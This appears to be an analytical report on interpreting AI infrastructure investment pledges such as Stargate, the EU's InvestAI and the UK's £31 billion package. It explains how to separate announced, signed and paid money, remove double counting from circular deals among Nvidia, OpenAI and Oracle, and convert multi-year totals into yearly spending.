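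At the same two rates, all seven sites would cost roughly $260–390 billion, so Stargate would need more sites to reach $500 billion, and more have appeared. In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). But the pledge came with no list of projects, so its backers can decide afterwards which ones count toward it.

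Oracle's part of the financing has become firmer. In November, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The last step was a $20 billion package, about half in shares and half in debt. The plan also includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to their own customer or let it pay later. Oracle's statement does not cover SoftBank's sites or OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle over the life of the contract.

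Companies as well as governments can guarantee loans. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reports that Nvidia was considering a backstop for a $250 billion loan, meaning a promise to cover it if the borrower cannot pay. The promise would make lenders more willing to lend, but it would add no money to the loan.

The Abilene site also shows why a cancelled plan may not reduce the world's computing power. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. The change matters for a forecast of OpenAI's largest training run, but much less for a forecast of all AI computing power.

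### InvestAI

The European Commission launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris in February 2025 (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). In EU programmes, to "mobilise" money means to get anyone to invest it, including private companies. Proto Thema (2025) reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said InvestAI would add €50 billion to bring the total to €200 billion. The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged the other €150 billion, three-quarters of the EU's headline figure.

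The Commission's total includes a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are large data centers for training AI models. In the table, the fund is assumed to be part of von der Leyen's €50 billion.

| Part of the €200 billion | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | Private intentions |
| Gigafactory fund | €20 billion | A mix of EU budget, national and private money, with no split given at the launch |
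| Rest of InvestAI | €30 billion | No breakdown given at the launch |

Little of the public part was new. The European Commission said its initial funding would come from existing programmes, naming Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme and InvestEU. Member states could add money from the regional development funds the EU had already allotted them. The EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors. In a fund of this kind, public money usually absorbs losses first, so that private investors will accept a lower return. Forecasters should therefore not count the full €20 billion as public spending.

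The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, implied an inflated total of €220 billion by describing the fund as "another €20 billion" on top of the €200 billion. The fund is also easy to confuse with the EU's older target of €20 billion a year in AI investment, which covers different money.

Ten months after the launch, no gigafactory could have won money from the fund, because the competition had not opened. In December 2025 the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, signed a memorandum of understanding (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The bank would advise groups that had expressed interest, and the formal call for proposals would follow in early 2026. Any loans from the bank were only "potential". Meanwhile the plan had grown from four gigafactories to as many as five with the same €20 billion, which cuts the average from €5 billion to as little as €4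 billion each.

The Commission also called its €10 billion of support for AI Factories, an earlier and smaller programme built around public supercomputers, the largest public investment in AI in the world. That is hard to accept unless the comparison is between single programmes, because Bank of America forecast up to $56 billion of Chinese government spending on AI in the same year.

### The UK's £31 billion

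In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the British government announced that American technology companies were committing £31 billion to the UK. The government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists the amounts, so this total is much easier to sort than the other two.

| Company | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | Infrastructure and running costs, 2025–2028 |
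| Google | £5 billion | Capex, research and engineering over two years |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data center capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its UK business through 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £0.5 billion | Data centers |
| Scale AI | £0.04 billion | Larger European headquarters |
| Total | About £31.4 billion | |

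Every item in the package is private money, and most count as intentions. Much of the money won't be spent on equipment. Microsoft said that only $15 billion of its $30 billion (£22 billion) was capex and that the rest would support ongoing operations, including a workforce of 6,000. Even if all the money from Google, CoreWeave, BlackRock and the British company AI Pathfinder went on data centers, infrastructure spending, including Microsoft's capex, would be about £19 billion, or 61% of the total. The true amount is lower because Google's £5 billion also pays for research.

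The package also overlaps with earlier plans. Microsoft's four-year period began in January 2025, more than eight months before the announcement. Salesforce presented its money as an extension of a $4 billion pledge from 2023. The government also mentioned a $5 billion investment that Oracle was "reaffirming" and £8 billion that Amazon had announced earlier. The package reaches £31 billion without either, but a reader could easily add them. The defence think tank RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector* lists £22 billion from Microsoft, £11 billion from Nvidia and £5 billion from Google, a total of £38 billion. The government's list gives no amount for Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the other investors.

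The government said that the investments "have been injected into the UK today". But six months later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the figures as a pipeline of projects at different stages. He was responding to a March 2026 report in *The Guardian* that the sector was "riddled" with "phantom investments" and that some of the data centers might not be new (Capacity, 2026). Narayan told City AM that nobody was claiming to operate "sixty-eight billion or whatever" of data centers already (*AI minister defends billions amid 'phantom funding' scrutiny*). He said that there were live data centers in Lanarkshire and that construction was under way in the north-east of England.

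Narayan's defence is reasonable for a pipeline, but the government had not presented the money that way. The size of the pipeline is also unclear. In September the government described the £31 billion as additional to £44 billion of earlier investment, which makes £75 billion, not £68 billion.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its planned British data center project, in April 2026, citing regulation and the cost of energy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* attributed the full £31 billion to that project in its headline, though its article described the sum as wider investment. The government's list gives no amount for OpenAI or for Nscale, the British company that was to supply the chips, so the pause does not reduce the £31 billion total. It does remove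 computing power that the government had announced on the same day.

Nscale's site in Loughton, where Microsoft plans its supercomputer, has had difficulty with its grid connection, according to evidence given to the UK Parliament. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported that other data center projects were stalling in the planning system in October 2026. Planning was a known condition of some older pledges. In October 2024, the UK government announced that CyrusOne, an American developer, had promised £2.5 billion for sites that would open by the end of 2028, "subject to planning permission".

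A more extreme case lies outside the £31 billion list. Media Stream AI, a British company, said it had bought 10,000 AI chips from the computer maker Lenovo for its data centers. Lenovo told reporters it had sold the company none, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *He says he's built 'sovereign AI' data centres across the UK* (2026). Forecasters can sometimes check such claims with public records. Chip deliveries, planning files and satellite images are better checks on a pledge than a second press release.

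Public spending is no easier to check. In October 2026 the government told a parliamentary committee that its financial systems could not produce yearly figures for spending on digital and data projects, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). AI budgets are spread across many of the same projects, so an outsider would struggle to find a public figure to compare with the private £31 billion.

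### France, the Gulf and foreign money

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France in the same week that the European Commission launched InvestAI. Most of it was private or foreign, and the largest item was €30–50 billion from the UAE for a data center campus. Any money from European investors in the French total could also be part of the €150 billion behind InvestAI, so adding the French and EU totals without a list of projects could count the same money twice.

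Gulf pledges to invest in the US create the same overlap. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. MGX's stake in Stargate fits that description, so the same dollars could appear in both the UAE's pledge and Stargate's $500 billion. A table of "Gulf AI investment" could also easily mix the Gulf's own spending abroad with foreign spending in the Gulf, such as the $15.2 billion investment in the UAE that Microsoft announced in November 2025.

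The simplest rule for forecasting computing power is to assign each project to the country where the equipment will be and to record the source of the money separately. The UAE's French campus would then count once, under France, with its funding recorded as foreign sovereign money.

### Does public money draw in private money?

Governments criticized for contributing little can reasonably reply that public money is meant to be small because its purpose is to attract much more private investment. The European Commission said that its €10 billion for AI Factories "will unlock over ten times more private investment", or more than €100 billion. Governments can also attract investment without paying for it, by speeding up planning decisions or grid connections.

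A ratio of private to public money does not test this argument, because some of the private money would have come anyway. The relevant ratio is

money drawn in per unit of public money = (private investment with public support − private investment without it) ÷ public money

Suppose companies do invest €100 billion alongside the €10 billion of public money. If they would have invested €80 billion anyway, the public money drew in €20 billion, and the true ratio is two rather than ten. The Stargate announcement included no US public money, so its simple ratio would be infinite, which shows how little that ratio means.

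Direct evidence of what companies would have invested anyway is scarce, but British members of Parliament obtained some in February 2026. They asked companies about the US–UK technology agreement, which had been signed during the state visit and was suspended by then. In the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), Microsoft's Hugh Milward said that the company's investment "continues irrespective of" the agreement. Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, said that it had decided on two British data centers before the agreement, but that the agreement provided reassurance for a third, in Scotland.

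Both called the agreement "helpful", and neither described it as decisive. Companies have good reason to flatter the governments that regulate them, so this is fairly strong evidence that the agreement itself did not have a large effect. It is weaker evidence against an effect from other policies. When Microsoft announced its $30 billion, it credited the government's work on planning and electricity "in no small measure". Milward also told the committee that other parts of Britain's investment climate were perhaps more effective than the agreement at attracting money.

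Asked how the government would stop companies from withdrawing after OpenAI's pause, Narayan answered that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). If so, ministers cannot take full credit when companies decide to invest.

Better evidence of whether public money drew in private investment would start with when companies approved their projects. Internal approval before the public offer would suggest that the offer changed little, while approval conditional on the offer would suggest that it mattered. The EU's gigafactory competition could also provide evidence, because some groups will narrowly lose. If they build data centers of a similar size anyway, the fund probably did not draw in much private money. With at most five winners, though, researchers would have to study the projects individually rather than rely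 on statistics.

A third test compares a country's share of a company's spending before and after the policy. Microsoft's $15 billion of British capex averages $3.75 billion a year, about 2.6% of its worldwide capex of $145.3 billion in fiscal 2026. That worldwide total has been growing by more than half each year, so British spending would rise quickly even if Britain's share stayed the same. A rising share would suggest that British policy had made a difference.

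Even a rising share might only mean that the money had moved. Richardson told the committee that CoreWeave considers all of Europe when deciding where to invest. A subsidy that brought a data center to Scotland instead of Norway would be a success for the British government but would leave the world's computing power unchanged. Public support raises the world total only if it gets something built that companies could not or would not have built elsewhere, for example by paying for a power line where electricity is the bottleneck. A forecaster of AI progress should therefore ask for evidence that this has happened before adding any "mobilised" money to yearly spending.

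## Taking out money that is counted twice

A list of AI investments can add up to far too much even if every payment on it is real, because money passes from company to company and each one reports it. National accountants face the same problem when they measure a country's output. They count either final purchases or value added, instead of every sale along the chain. A final purchase is one whose buyer keeps the product rather than reselling it or building it into something else. Value added is a company's sales minus what it paid other companies for the goods and services it used up. Both methods give the same total.

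In this invented example, an AI lab pays a cloud company $10 billion. The cloud company buys $30 billion of servers, and $20 billion of that goes to a chipmaker. The chipmaker then invests $5 billion in the lab.

| Transaction | Headline | New physical investment |
|---|---|---|
| Lab rents computing from the cloud company | $10 billion | $0 |
| Cloud company buys servers | $30 billion | $30 billion |
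| Server maker buys chips | $20 billion | $0, because the price of the servers includes them |
| Chipmaker buys shares in the lab | $5 billion | $0 |
| Total | $65 billion | $30 billion |

Value added gives the same answer. If the chipmaker and the server maker buy nothing else from other companies, the chipmaker adds $20 billion and the server maker adds $10 billion.

National accountants might also count the lab's $10 billion as investment in research, but a forecaster of computing power needs only the value of the new equipment, $30 billion.

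### Chips, servers and rented capacity

Nvidia's sales and the hyperscalers' capex overlap heavily. In a quarterly report filed in August, Nvidia (2026) reported data center sales of $164.3 billion for the six months to late July, including $91.8 billion to hyperscale customers. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of a later filing, gives $107.6 billion and $60.1 billion for the next three months. Nvidia's data center sales over the nine months were about $272 billion, including about $152 billion to hyperscale customers.

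Over almost the same period, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $515 billion on capex. Adding all of Nvidia's data center sales gives $787 billion, but the four companies' capex already includes most of the $152 billion in sales to Nvidia's hyperscale customers. Subtracting that amount leaves about $635 billion. This is approximate, because Nvidia's hyperscale group may include other companies, such as Oracle.

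Nvidia also sells many chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to cloud companies. Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where the direct buyer has its headquarters. Taiwan therefore accounted for $27 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion of revenue in the quarter to July, although many of those chips end up elsewhere. A forecaster who treated the $27 billion as Taiwanese AI investment and added it to the capex of American companies would count most of it twice.

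The same rule applies to Nvidia's own suppliers. Nvidia spent $24.1 billion on producing what it sold that quarter, so Nvidia itself contributed about three-quarters of its revenue. Adding the sales of the factories and memory makers that supply it to Nvidia's revenue would count much of the $24.1 billion twice.

Investment in chip factories can also be counted twice. In *The Gonzo Size of the HyperScaler DataCenter Investment Boom*, the economist Brad DeLong guessed that capex in 2026 would be $54 billion at the chip manufacturer TSMC, $40 billion at Samsung and $25 billion at Nvidia. He suspected that Nvidia's money would mostly help pay for the other two companies' factories, so he could not tell whether the total expansion was $94 billion or $119 billion. His figure for Nvidia looks too high, because the company spent $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in six months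 and had committed $7 billion for the rest of its fiscal year. Forecasters of computing power can leave out all three amounts anyway, because the factories contribute to data centers only through their chips, which server prices already include.

Gartner's September 2025 table has separate lines for AI chips ($209 billion in 2025), AI servers ($268 billion) and rented AI computing ($18 billion). The published total is exactly the sum of all nine lines in the table, so Gartner subtracted nothing at that stage. It could already have left the price of chips out of the server line, but the release doesn't mention this, and the amounts make it unlikely. If it had, servers with their chips would have cost up to $477 billion, 50% more than IDC's $318 billion for AI infrastructure that year.

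If all the chips went into servers or devices counted on other lines, removing the chips and the rented computing would lower Gartner's total by 15%, from $1,479 billion to $1,251 billion. Data center spending would fall by 46%, from $495 billion to $268 billion. The total would still grow 37% in 2026, because the overlap grows about as fast as everything else. This kind of double counting therefore matters most when a forecaster converts a level of spending into a number of chips.

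### Backlogs and leases

A customer's commitment to a cloud company also appears in that company's backlog, so adding the two counts one contract twice. Adding the capex that will serve the contract counts much of the same money a third time, since the cloud company expects the customer's payments to cover the cost of its servers. Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion and spent $56 billion on capex in its latest fiscal year, according to *One Dollar, Three Income Statements*, a guide to AI financing by the pseudonymous blogger theboringfinanceguy, with figures to July 2026. A forecaster can treat the backlog as evidence that Oracle's capex will continue, but should not add it to the capex.

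Adding up one customer's commitments can also count money twice. theboringfinanceguy puts OpenAI's promises to seven suppliers at roughly $1.25 trillion. Six of the promises have stated amounts, which add up to $1.15 trillion and leave about $100 billion for an agreement with Nvidia. But Nvidia offered to pay OpenAI up to $100 billion, so the total appears to include money flowing in the opposite direction. The total also includes about $90 billion for AMD's chips and $300 billion for Oracle's cloud. The business news site Quartz describes AMD's chips as part of the project with Oracle, so Oracle's price may already cover some of them.

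Backlogs also vary in how firmly they bind the customer. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Its commitments to cloud companies are harder to cancel. As Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic must pay for its computing while its own customers can leave at any time. The cloud companies' backlog is therefore contractually firm, but Anthropic will have to pay much of it from revenue its customers haven't committed to.

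Leased data centers can also be counted twice, because the developer reports the construction cost and a tenant with a finance lease may report roughly that amount as capex. Goldman Sachs removed finance leases from its total for this reason. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's, a credit rating agency, had counted $662 billion of hyperscalers' data center leases that had not yet begun. These commitments include years of future rent, so they should not be added to construction costs either.

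Sometimes more than two companies report one site. SB Energy is developing a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, and in return the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. A list of investments could count the campus three times, as SB Energy's construction, OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee. Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to transfer to other companies, which may then report them as their own. The simplest method is to count each building once, in the owner's accounts, when it is built.

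### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, Axios and other news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's sales extended to a full year, was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. The earlier figure was higher because it counted sales through cloud companies the way Anthropic does, which investors had wanted so they could compare the two companies.

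If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. This is called gross revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net revenue. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

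Suppose the cloud provider keeps $30 of the $100, an invented split, and both companies agree about which of them is the seller.

| Method | Lab's revenue | Cloud provider's revenue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab reports gross | $100 | $30 | $130 |
| Lab reports net | $70 | $100 | $170 |

The customer spent $100 in both cases. Adding the revenue of labs and cloud providers therefore overstates spending on AI under either method, and the size of the error depends on the method.

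Microsoft and OpenAI are the largest real example. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). To measure what the rest of the economy pays for AI, a forecaster should subtract the revenue Microsoft gets from OpenAI before adding the two companies' sales.

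Gross revenue is closer to what customers spend. Net revenue is a better guide to how much a lab can spend on computing, because the lab never receives its partners' share. Comparing a net figure with a gross one distorts growth. One estimate put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $25 billion in early 2026. If that was a net figure, revenue had doubled by October, but comparing it with the $70 billion gross figure would make revenue appear to have nearly tripled.

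### Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle

The best-known circular deals, in which a supplier invests in or lends to its own customer, involve Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia said it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as the equipment came into use, according to Quartz. Within a week, *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) stated that Nvidia "is investing" the $100 billion. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the two companies had still not signed a deal.

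Nvidia eventually paid $30 billion in February 2026 as part of a much larger funding round, according to theboringfinanceguy. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a payment of that size but don't confirm it. The company spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, and its holdings in private companies rose by $29 billion.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth up to $300 billion over five years from 2027. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, made in the same round as Nvidia's, is also partly conditional.

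| Deal | Announced | Signed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | $50 billion | $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on conditions such as a stock market listing | At most $15 billion by July 2026 |
| OpenAI's cloud contract with Oracle | Up to $300 billion | About $300 billion, in Oracle's backlog | Little, because the contract starts in 2027 |

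Oracle needs servers to fulfil the contract, and many of those it buys contain Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's $30 billion could therefore return to Nvidia as revenue, after being counted as OpenAI's funding, Oracle's revenue and Oracle's capex. Under the netting rule, only Oracle's equipment purchases count as physical investment.

In August 2026 Nvidia signed memorandums with several investors who aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, but it warned that these may never become definitive agreements. Any money the investors raise will pay for data centers and chips that other companies report as capex. It therefore belongs in the "announced" column, and adding it to capex forecasts would count the same spending twice.

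### Demand that the seller finances

Double counting is an addition error that a forecaster can correct. Critics of circular deals also worry that customers may buy less once their suppliers stop funding them. In the invented example, the $30 billion of servers exists whatever the chipmaker does. But without the chipmaker's $5 billion, the lab might be able to pay the cloud company only half as much the following year. If the cloud company kept buying $3 of servers for every $1 of rent, its purchases would fall by $15 billion.

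Telecom went through something similar around 2000, when equipment makers such as Cisco and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products. Just before the crash, these loans exceeded 10% of the two companies' annual revenue, Kahn writes. The equipment was real, but many customers failed and left the lenders with bad debts. Global Crossing went further and made "round-trip" deals, in which two companies bought equal amounts from each other to raise their reported revenue. theboringfinanceguy finds nothing in the public record of the AI deals that matches this, because chips and computing capacity do change hands.

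The critics' strongest point is that outsiders cannot tell how much these companies would buy without help. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School makes this argument in Estrada's *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, reportedly raised concerns internally in spring 2026 about how the company chose which borrowers' loans to guarantee and how it valued those guarantees. The US securities regulator is also investigating Nvidia's accounting, but its focus is unclear, so the investigation is weak evidence about circular deals.

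According to Quartz, Nvidia told critics in late 2025 that its deals were tiny compared with its revenue and that the startups it backed earned most of their money from outside customers. The claim about size was reasonable then, since Nvidia's purchases of shares had equalled 1.4% of its revenue in the six months to July 2025. In the same period a year later, they equalled 24%. Some of that money went to companies that do not buy Nvidia's chips, but the proportion is now too large to dismiss.

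Nvidia also supports customers without buying their shares. Under agreements worth $36 billion, AI cloud companies buy its equipment and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from them. The promise shrinks as other customers rent that capacity, so adding it to those customers' contracts would count the same servers twice. Nvidia argues that the cloud companies have plenty of demand but cannot borrow on good terms. If so, its support speeds up purchases that the cloud companies would eventually make anyway.

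Hyperscalers, which mostly finance themselves, still account for 56% of Nvidia's data center sales. But sales to the other group, which includes AI cloud companies, grew 195% in a year and made up more than half of the growth in data center sales. Hyperscalers' purchases also depend partly on labs they fund, as Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI shows.

Revenue from outside customers is the best evidence that the labs can cover their own costs. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, including $17.2 billion paid to Microsoft, so investors had to cover most of its spending. Since then, its annualized revenue has reached about $50 billion. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion (gross) in May 2026. Demand from paying customers is growing fast, but the labs' commitments are growing too.

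Forecasters should count servers in full in the year companies install them, whoever financed the purchase, and apply any doubts about financing to later years. New Street Research, as reported by Kahn, estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would lead to about $35 billion of chip purchases or leases. At that ratio, Nvidia's $30 billion supports $105 billion of purchases over several years. All of those purchases would be at risk if they depended on Nvidia's money and OpenAI could replace none of it. If OpenAI cut its purchases only by the amount it lost, $30 billion would be at risk. Nvidia sold $272 billion of data center products in nine months, so losing even the larger amount would slow its growth without ending it. The effect would be much greater if Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped funding the labs at the same time.

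## Putting multi-year totals on a yearly basis

Even with duplicates removed, a total may cover one year or thirty. Forecasters of AI progress need the amount for each year, because chips installed in 2030 cannot train a model in 2027. Publishers can also make a figure larger by choosing a longer period. A company that spends $50 billion a year can truthfully announce $50 billion for one year, $200 billion over four years or $500 billion over ten.

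### Splitting a total over its years

The quickest method is to divide the total *T* by the number of years *n*. That assumes level spending, which is unrealistic for AI in the 2020s. If spending grows at a constant yearly rate *g* instead, then

first-year spending = *T* × *g* ÷ ((1 + *g*)^*n* − 1)

and each later year is (1 + *g*) times the year before. The table applies this to $500 billion over four years, the size of the Stargate pledge, in billions of dollars. The 72% row uses Epoch AI's trend for hyperscaler capex.

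| Yearly growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 50% | 62 | 92 | 138 | 208 |
| 72% | 46 | 80 | 137 | 236 |
| 100% | 33 | 67 | 133 | 267 |

After two years, spending totals $250 billion on the flat path but only $100 billion on the doubling path, so a slow start is weak evidence that a pledge is failing.

To find the growth rate between two years, the formula is

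*g* = (last year ÷ first year)^(1 ÷ steps) − 1

where the number of steps is one less than the number of years covered. Spending from 2026 to 2031 covers six years but has only five steps of growth.

### Base years

The starting year can change the growth rate a lot. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, put worldwide capex on AI data centers at $300–400 billion in 2025, $400–450 billion in 2026 and roughly $1 trillion in 2028. Growth to 2028 could be from 36% a year, starting from $400 billion in 2025, to 58% a year, starting from $400 billion in 2026. Three more years at those rates would bring spending in 2031 to $2.5 trillion or almost $4 trillion.

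McKinsey has described one projection of data center demand, about 220 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, in two ways. *The cost of compute* says demand "could almost triple by 2030". *Beyond compute* has it growing 22% a year and reaching nearly six times its 2020 level. Both are right, but the 22% rate fits the near-tripling over five years. Nearly sixfold growth over ten years is less than 20% a year, and applying 22% to the whole decade would give more than sevenfold growth.

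### Meta's $600 billion and $825 billion

At a White House dinner in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest "at least $600 billion through 2028" in the US. He gave no starting date. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later said this was the "total envelope" of its US plans, including business operations. Meta's official statement, printed in w.media's *Meta to invest over US$ 600 billion in AI data centers*, also included "workforce expansion", so the pledge covers more than capex. By January, Fortune (2026) described it as another $600 billion "in the next two years", although the end of 2028 was almost three years away.

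| Reading of the $600 billion | Years | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 through 2028 | 4 | $150 billion |
| 2026 through 2028 | 3 | $200 billion |
| "The next two years" | 2 | $300 billion |

The $600 billion pledge sounded enormous in 2025 but looks smaller beside Meta's actual spending. Meta expects $135–145 billion of capex in 2026. If the whole pledge were capex for 2026 to 2028, Meta could reach it by increasing capex 38% a year. But its capex nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), so Meta could meet the pledge even if capex growth slowed sharply. The comparison is rough because Meta's capex is worldwide and the pledge covers only the US.

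In October 2026 a larger figure appeared. InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, has a headline about Meta preparing to spend a record $825 billion on AI infrastructure, with no period. The total comes from Meta's quarterly filing and has three parts, set out in 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese financial news report:

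- $355.7 billion of leases that have not yet started
- $454.5 billion of purchase contracts that Meta generally cannot cancel, including some for VR headsets and smart glasses
- up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over five years

The total includes the full $14.7 billion. Meta will owe less if the cloud provider sells some of that capacity to other customers, so a careful forecaster would treat that amount as a maximum.

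The $825 billion covers commitments of different lengths, so dividing it by a single number of years doesn't give a reliable yearly figure. The leases start between 2026 and 2036, and Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), from its March accounts, gives terms of up to 30 years for the leases it had signed by then. A 30-year lease starting in 2036 would run until 2066. The payment schedule for the purchase contracts is much more useful. It shows about $121.4 billion due in 2027, which is 27% of the contracts' value and 15% of the headline total.

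Even that yearly amount is a minimum. In March, Meta had $47.65 billion of contract payments due in 2027. Three months later the total was $81.7 billion, and by the end of September it was two and a half times the March figure. Companies keep signing contracts for a year as it approaches, so the 2029 payments listed in the 2026 accounts will probably be much too low. A forecaster would be wrong to read the smaller amounts listed for later years as a planned cut.

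Adding the $600 billion to the $825 billion would count some payments twice, since both include money that Meta will spend in the US in 2027 and 2028. Renewed pledges can also be double-counted. Suppose a company promises $500 billion for 2025–2028, then a year later promises $600 billion for 2026–2029. If the new pledge replaces the old one and each is spread evenly over its years, the company will spend $125 billion in 2025 and $600 billion over the next four years, or $725 billion in total. Adding the two pledges gives $1.1 trillion.

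### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI's long-run figure has changed several times, and so has the period it covers. The yearly averages below assume that "by 2030" means the five years from 2026 to 2030.

| Date | Total | Period | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion of commitments | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion of computing | By 2030 | $120 billion |
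| July 2026, press reports | About $750 billion of computing | By 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, company presentation | About $856 billion of computing and infrastructure | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The $1.4 trillion figure is from Fortune (2025), and the $750 billion figure is from Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. The $600 billion and $856 billion figures are from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The $856 billion total is 39% lower than the $1.4 trillion total, but its yearly average is only 2% lower. Stan points out that the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may be partly a change of definition, because only the later figure explicitly includes infrastructure.

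Dividing the $856 billion evenly over five years implies that OpenAI would pay $171 billion for computing in 2026, which is implausible. It expected about $36 billion of revenue that year, and the gap would account for about half of the $278 billion negative cash flow it expected over all five years. Its partners finance much of the construction, which eases the problem, but spending that rises each year is more realistic. At 50% growth a year, spending would start at about $65 billion and reach about $329 billion in 2030, when OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion. That last year would make up more than a third of the total.

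The contracts behind such totals also end at different times. 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, a Chinese business news report, puts OpenAI's contract with Amazon at $138 billion over eight years and its contract with Microsoft at $250 billion, with no published schedule. Oracle's contract, worth up to $300 billion, runs for five years from 2027. If the Amazon contract began in 2026 and payments on both the Amazon and Oracle contracts were level, about $326 billion of their combined $438 billion would fall due by the end of 2030.

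The same care applies when comparing companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, put $517 billion for Anthropic beside $750 billion for OpenAI and noted that they total over $1 trillion. But the Anthropic figure is a sum of signed deals, while the OpenAI figure is projected spending to 2030, so the combined total does not describe any particular set of years.

### McKinsey's $5.2 trillion

In April 2025, McKinsey estimated that the world would need to invest $6.7 trillion in data centers by 2030, including $5.2 trillion for AI. Both figures are cumulative totals, but McKinsey's *The data center dividend* describes investments as "projected to reach nearly $7 trillion by 2030", which a reader could easily mistake for the yearly level in 2030.

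MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a bank's chart based on McKinsey's estimate, can lead to a different mistake, because it compares five years of spending with the size of economies, which normally means their output in one year. A country that produces $2 trillion a year looks much smaller than $5.2 trillion of AI spending, but it produces $10 trillion over the same five years.

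McKinsey's yearly capacity figures allow a better split than dividing the spending evenly. In McKinsey's *Data center demands*, AI capacity grows by 13 GW in 2025 and by 31 GW in 2030, totaling 124 GW over the six years. If every gigawatt costs the same, spending on AI data centers is about $545 billion in 2025 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. An even split gives $867 billion a year over six years, or $1.04 trillion a year over the "next five years" that McKinsey mentions elsewhere.

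But some of the spending may add no capacity at all. McKinsey's three scenarios for AI add 78, 125 and 205 GW and cost $3.7 trillion, $5.2 trillion and $7.9 trillion. A straight line fits all three closely:

cost ≈ $1.1 trillion + $33 billion × GW added

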